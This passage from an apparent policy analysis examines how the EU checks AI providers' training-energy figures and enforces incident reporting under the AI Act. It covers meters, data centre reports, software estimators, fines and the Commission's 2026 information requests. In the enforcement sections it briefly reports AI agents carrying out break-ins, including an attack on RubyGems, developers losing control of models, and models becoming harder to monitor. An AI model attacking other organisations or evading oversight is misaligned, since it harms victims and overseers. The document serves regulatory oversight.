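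This works best when one company trains one model on its own group of servers. In a shared cluster, somebody has to divide the metered electricity among the users, and each user's share depends on the method. For example, two customers might each use half of the GPU-hours, with one drawing 1.3 kilowatts per GPU and the other 0.9. Dividing the electricity by time would assign 50% to each customer, while dividing it by power would assign 59% to the first.

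Energy use is also harder to check when a provider rents its computing, because the data centre operator owns the meters. German law partly solves this problem. Ebert and colleagues explain that Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centre operators to tell each customer every year how much energy is directly attributable to that customer. A provider that trained its model in a German data centre should therefore be able to get a figure from the operator's meters, and would struggle to justify entering "N/A" on the Code's form. However, an annual total may cover more than one model.

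EU law also requires some companies to have energy audits. According to Ebert and colleagues, a company that uses more than 10 terajoules a year (2.8 GWh) needs one at least every four years, and one that uses more than 85 terajoules (23.6 GWh) needs an energy management system with regular audits. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would exceed both thresholds. But these audits cover a company's energy use as a whole, and the legal minimum criteria do not prescribe how to measure it, so an auditor could complete one without calculating a figure for any model.

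### What EU data centre reports can add

Large data centres' energy reports are the only evidence in the table that already goes to the authorities every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires a report for each physical location, giving the previous calendar year's total energy use and the energy used by the computing equipment alone. Operators must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, so an auditor could later trace a figure to the meter that produced it.

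The Commission, which supervises model providers, can already see every site's report. But the regulation treats each site's figures as commercially confidential and does not mention their use under the AI Act.

A site report could confirm a very large training run. In the first reporting round, the average German data centre used about 14 GWh in a year, according to *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a 2025 study for the Commission by EY, AIT and the Borderstep Institute. The Llama run would have used about three times as much, so it would stand out in the report of any site that hosted it. A smaller run, or one spread over several sites, could be indistinguishable from other customers' work. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where these rules do not apply.

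The data from the first round was also poor. Simon Hinterholzer, a Borderstep researcher, says in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* that some sites reported more energy for their computing equipment than for the whole building, which is impossible. Only a minority of data centres submitted anything, and some member states sent no data. Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* adds that no member state could supply full information. In Germany, 335 data centres reported out of 529 in a commercial directory, but some of the others may have been too small to have to report, so these figures don't give a compliance rate.

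Part of the problem was that operators could omit several figures for technical reasons in the first year. Colocation data centres are likely to be a longer-lasting problem because the operator manages the building and the customers manage their own servers, so neither has all the information.

Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), which analysed reports from 748 data centres, recommends plausibility checks on the data. The European Commission took up the idea in the March 2026 draft of its new rating scheme, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), which provides for automatic checks that warn operators about likely errors. Such checks can catch a report that a building uses less energy than the servers inside it, but not a false number that looks reasonable. The draft also allows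 well-founded estimates where no recognised method exists, and leaves "(partial) certification or auditing" of the data to a later review.

The Commission published the scheme on 21 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it, and that the Commission plans its first review by the end of 2028. The July draft set 15 August 2027 as the date for the first labels, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*.

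The labels could help outsiders check one input to a model's energy figure, the PUE. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026), class A covers a PUE of up to 1.15 and class D a PUE between 1.35 and 1.5. If a provider claimed a PUE of 1.1 for a site with a class D label, anyone could see the conflict. For a run like Llama 3.1 405B, using a class D PUE instead of 1.1 would raise the total from 44 GWh to between 54 and 60 GWh.

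This check depends on the accuracy of the operator's own report, and operators may soon have more reason to make their figures look better. The Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Borderstep study recommends that they include a limit on PUE. An operator just above such a limit could appear to comply by slightly understating its PUE.

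### How accurate are software estimates?

A provider without meters may rely on software that estimates energy use. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) tested two popular tools against a physical meter: the ML Emissions Calculator, which multiplies running time by a fixed power rating, and CodeCarbon, which relies on sensor readings.

Fischer plugged a workstation with one GPU into a cheap household energy meter, pointed a camera at the display and used image recognition to read the numbers. The workstation ran 30 image classification models and 20 language models, ranging from about 2 million to 24 billion parameters. Each image model ran for two minutes and each language model for 15, and Fischer averaged the results of three runs.

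| Method | Error compared with the meter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power rating | From 40% too low to 40% too high | Too high for small models and too low for large ones |
| CodeCarbon | 20–30% too low | Too low throughout, because the sensors miss parts such as the power supply |

The GPU's fixed rating was 300 watts, but the whole computer drew up to 534 watts with one of the largest models. CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models better because it responds to how hard the hardware is working.

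Adding 25–43% to a CodeCarbon figure would cancel out an underestimate of 20–30%. This correction might be reasonable for a similar workstation, but it is much less safe for a large training run, because Fischer tested only inference on a single machine. The experiments used 20 kilowatt-hours altogether, about two million times less than the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. A data centre also has networks and cooling systems that a workstation lacks. Fischer notes that household meters would not work there and suggests metering each outlet of the power distribution units.

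An auditor should ask how the software got its numbers. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), on AI in education, explains that CodeCarbon assumes 50% of a chip's rated power when it cannot read the hardware. For an H100, that would be 350 watts whatever the chip was doing. The reported energy figure would be that assumed wattage multiplied by time, though it would look like a measurement.

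*The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) used CodeCarbon for some of its tests and another tool, Bench360, for the rest. Both read the same power counter on Nvidia's chips, ten times a second. Close agreement between the two would be weak evidence that their readings are accurate, because an error in the counter would affect both. An independent check needs a separate instrument, such as a meter on the power supply.

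The same study argues that CodeCarbon's error does not affect comparisons because the error is consistent. This is true for large differences but not for small ones. Suppose one model uses 100 watt-hours and another uses 110. If the software understates the first by 20% and the second by 30%, it will report 80 and 77, and the less efficient model will appear more efficient. Fischer also found much larger errors when models ran on the main processor instead of the GPU, so comparisons between different kinds of hardware need particular care.

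### Do the standards require an outside check?

Comparing two companies' figures requires a common standard, because even better-measured figures would not be comparable if only one company included failed experiments. The G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (May 2026) lists the main candidates.

| Standard | Status | What it covers |
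|---|---|---|
| ITU-T L.1801, with its twin ETSI ES 204 135 | ITU version in force since February 2026; ETSI version a final draft in April | Environmental effects over an AI system's whole life, including training and inference |
| IEEE P7100 | In development | Energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency, with methods for separating AI from other work on shared machines |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | European technical report | Guidance on greener AI and on ways to measure its effects |
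| AFNOR Spec 2314 | French pre-standard | Calculation methods, and rules for making accurate and verifiable claims |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | International technical report | An overview of environmental issues and possible metrics |

All of them are voluntary, and the overview mentions no requirement for outside assurance. IEEE P7100 could be the most useful to an auditor because it directly addresses the problem of shared clusters. Experts from ISO, ITU and IEEE have been working on common indicators since October 2025, according to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Global approach of standardization*.

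The ITU and ETSI text is the most detailed of those already available. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) require companies to use measured kilowatt-hours when they have them, to report training separately from inference, and to document every calculation and assumption. The company itself must state whether its report complies fully or partly with the guidelines and justify any exceptions. The guidelines refer to an older standard for life-cycle studies, ITU-T L.1410 (ETSI ES 203 199), for the rules on critical review.

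Two companies could follow the guidelines and still publish figures that a customer could not compare. Each chooses its own unit, such as a certain number of prompt, output and "thinking" tokens. Each must also spread the training energy over its own estimate of how much the model will be used. For a 44 GWh training run, a forecast of 10 billion requests would add 4.4 watt-hours to each request, while a forecast of 100 billion would add only 0.44. An auditor could confirm the 44 GWh but not the number of future requests. ETSI advises caution with this kind of allocation.

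A much narrower standard or a delegated act would be enough for the AI Act's record if it defined which training runs count, where to measure the electricity and whether to include cooling.

### Has anyone verified a large model's training energy?

The G7 overview describes no case of an outside body checking a large model's reported training energy against meter readings. A company may have commissioned a private audit, but customers and researchers cannot rely on a result they have not seen.

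Mistral AI has come closest to publishing an energy figure that others have checked. Two consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed its life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2. Such a review can find mistakes in the method and unreasonable assumptions. However, the published study gives no energy figure for training, so the review did not give the public a verified one.

The published numbers for Llama 3.1 405B are consistent with one another, but they all come from Meta. Google's energy figure for chatbot prompts also comes from its own engineers, and it excludes training.

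### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for audits is that nobody outside the company can otherwise test the inputs. The Act's aim of verifiable documentation is hard to meet if the only evidence is the provider's own description. Without checks, data centre operators filed reports with impossible numbers, apparently more because of poor data than dishonesty, and an auditor would have noticed many of them. Audits would matter more if the Commission introduced an energy label for AI, because providers could then win customers by reporting lower energy use.

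Providers currently have little reason to lie, because the record is confidential, no limit applies to the energy a model may use, and a low figure earns no reward. The larger problem is that providers can choose what to count, and an audit would not solve it. Confidentiality would also be an obstacle to an audit, since the auditor would see how many chips a company has and where it keeps them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* names confidentiality and commercial sensitivity as the most notable difficulties with the existing data centre reports.

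The cost of an audit would depend mainly on whether the provider already had meters and well-kept records. If it came to $100,000, it would add less than 0.4% to the cost of the Llama run, which would be about $27 million at Erben and colleagues' rate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. A model at the 10^23 FLOP indicator would cost only about $70,000 to train, less than the audit. It would also use only about 116 MWh at Llama's estimated efficiency, so a large error in its reported figure would matter little.

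These numbers support compulsory audits only for the largest models, and only after the Commission has set a common method. Until then, the AI Office could use the plausibility test, which costs almost nothing, to decide which figures to examine more closely. Providers would also need to keep their job records and meter readings, because the Code's ten-year retention rule covers only the documentation, which contains the result and a short account of the method. If a provider deletes those records after a year, an auditor in the third year can check little more than whether the provider multiplied correctly.

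## How can the Commission enforce the duties?

The Commission has been able to enforce both duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The Commission may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

### Requests for information

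According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This includes the energy record and the internal notes on incidents that Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to keep. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

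A request for information is particularly useful when the duty to report is in doubt. If a provider decides that a break-in by its agent caused none of the four harms in Article 3(49) and reports nothing, the Commission can still ask it to list every break-in by its agents. If the provider leaves one out, the Commission can fine it for the incomplete answer without first proving that the break-in was reportable. The provider could still argue that the Act does not cover the model.

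### Evaluating a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so either to check a provider's compliance, if the information the Office requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

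Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access to a model can include its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can go beyond the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare the model for particular tests.

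After an incident, the AI Office could use an evaluation to recreate the situation and see whether the model behaves the same way again, or whether the provider's correction works. Evaluations would be much less help in proving that a report was late, because that depends on what the provider's staff knew and when. They would reveal almost nothing about training energy, although evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure might be able to measure inference energy.

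### Corrective measures and withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- (b) measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level
- (c) restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

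Point (a) covers the energy record, which Article 53 requires, so the Commission could tell a provider to replace a missing figure with an estimate. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which requires incident reports. Read literally, it therefore does not let the Commission request an overdue report, although point (c) lets the Commission request the withdrawal of a model.

Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, supports a wider reading because it provides that compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures, without excluding any. But a recital cannot add an article to the list. The gap makes little practical difference, since the Commission can use Article 91 to request the facts the report should have contained.

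The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a provisional finding of an infringement, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because the Act does not mention interim measures and the article that authorises this part of the regulation allows only rules on procedure.

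### Fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

| Failure | Ground for a fine | What the Commission would have to show |
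|---|---|---|
| Late or missing incident report | Infringement of Article 55(1)(c) | The incident was reportable, and the provider delayed unduly |
| False incident report | Infringement of Article 55(1)(c) | The provider knew, or should have known, that the report was wrong |
| Missing energy figure | Infringement of Article 53(1)(a), or ignoring a request to supply the figure | The provider could have measured or estimated it |
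| False energy figure | Infringement of Article 53(1)(a), or misleading information if the provider sent it in reply to a request | The figure was wrong, and not just imprecise |
| Refusing access for an evaluation | Failure to give access under Article 92 | The Commission made a valid request |

Negligence could be the hardest part of an incident case. A provider that never looked at its logs was probably negligent, but one with good monitoring that missed a single event among billions of requests may not have been.

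The size of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take account of commitments made in the Code of Practice. The Code's form allows signatories to enter "N/A" for energy, so a signatory that did so would probably face a small fine or none. Before the Commission decides, the provider sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

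The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. Each information request restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

The best-known incidents happened before the Commission could fine anyone, and EU law generally does not allow a penalty for conduct that ended before the penalty applied. The Commission would have a better case if a report was still missing on 2 August, when its powers began. It could then argue that the failure continued after that date, though no court has considered the point.

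### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Two days later, Borak (2026) reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report in The Star, 2026).

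Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes some of the Commission's security questions, which covered how providers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

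The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their own incidents. The news agency dpa-AFX had reported the requests by 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to a news report that Uuk summarises, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

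Some accounts from October conflate the two rounds of requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes a speech on 14 October in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use as topics of the requests. Five days earlier, she had described the first requests in similar terms and said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Those topics therefore seem to come from the August round, while the detailed questions about incidents came later.

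On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, telling Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

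Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the investigations may concern the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks more than the duty to report incidents. That would be easier to prove in one respect, because the Commission would not have to show that a break-in caused one of the four harms. It would still have to show that the Act's exclusion for research and testing does not apply.

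Opening an investigation is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the Commission can close one without a fine. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

### How can the AI Office learn of an incident that a provider does not report?

The simplest way for the Commission to enforce the duties is to ask companies for information, as it did when it wanted to know how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had had. But it has to know which companies to ask, and it can check their answers only if it has information from another source.

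**The scientific panel.** A request for information needs less support from the panel than an alert does. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, says a request needs a third of the members, or 20 of 60. The Commission then decides whether to send the request to the provider. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Its members mostly work outside AI companies, so they are more likely to recognise the importance of a known event than to discover a secret one.

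Companies that build on the model may see the same fault in their own products, and they have a dedicated channel for complaints about the model's provider. They also have some influence, because the Commission must hear their views before it closes proceedings that began with their complaint. But they depend on the provider's model, which may discourage them from complaining.

The Commission is most likely to learn from employees about incidents that outsiders can't see, such as the theft of a model's weights. The AI Office promises to treat their reports confidentially, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements. But many employees of the largest developers work in the United States, where their protection against dismissal depends mainly on American law.

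**Victims, researchers and the press.** Outsiders exposed several of the 2026 incidents, including the attack on the software registry RubyGems. An organisation like RubyGems has no obvious dedicated channel for reporting an incident, because the European Commission describes its public complaint tool as being for infringements by providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A victim can still write to the AI Office, but a complaint form for anyone harmed by a model would be an easy improvement.

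### Is it safer to report or to stay silent?

A provider that reports an incident can expect questions, and perhaps an evaluation, which it would avoid by staying silent unless somebody found out. Suppose reporting would cost a company €20 million in legal work, delays and lost customers, and the fine for hiding the incident would be €300 million. On these costs alone, silence is cheaper if the chance of a fine is below 20 ÷ 300, or about 7%.

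In this example, doubling the chance of a fine would deter a company as much as doubling the fine. The Commission cannot exceed the maximum fine in Article 101, but it can get better at finding hidden incidents. It already has a fairly good chance of finding out when an agent attacks another organisation, because the victim may notice. It is much less likely to find out about a theft or a loss of control inside the developer's own systems, so the incentive to stay silent is strongest there.

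Supporters of strict enforcement argue that the Act relies too heavily on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify providers' claims. That capacity is still small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began.

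Fear of punishment can discourage candid reports, and aviation provides some evidence for protecting those who report. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year on their own errors and near misses, when reporting could get them into trouble. In 2001, Denmark made the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for events they reported within 72 hours, though failing to report remained punishable. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year.

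The increase shows that protecting people can lead them to report more, but not that this made flying safer. Controllers are also individuals who fear for their jobs, whereas an AI developer is a company with lawyers and commercial secrets. Still, the Danish scheme shows that a regulator can both punish failures to report and protect those who report.

The United States also separates collecting aviation safety reports from punishing violations. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects their confidential reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The AI Act does not separate these roles.

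In cartel cases, the first company to reveal a secret agreement to the Commission can already escape a fine entirely. This works because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. An AI developer that hides an incident on its own has less to fear, unless an employee or a victim might reveal it.

A sensible policy would be to reduce fines substantially for providers that report promptly and fully, and to reserve the highest fines for concealment. The Commission could do much of this without changing the Act, since it already has to consider the nature and gravity of an infringement. It would have to announce the policy in advance, because a company deciding whether to report cannot rely on a reduction that the Commission might not give. The reduction should not apply to the failure behind the incident if the provider knowingly ignored a danger. Otherwise, a company could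 neglect its security and escape the consequences by filing a report.

### Has any enforcement step concerned energy?

No publicly known enforcement step has concerned the energy record. Regnier described the August requests as "mostly" about safety and copyright, and the later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about incidents. The August requests are not public, so they may also have covered other subjects. If the AI Office asked any provider for its full technical documentation, it should have received the energy figure too. The European Ombudsman's inquiry into the Code's energy fields examined the Commission's conduct, so it was not enforcement against a provider.

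The low priority of energy disclosure is understandable after a summer of break-ins. But if the AI Office asked each provider of a systemic-risk model for its energy figure and method, it would at least learn how many had entered "N/A", which nobody outside the companies now knows.
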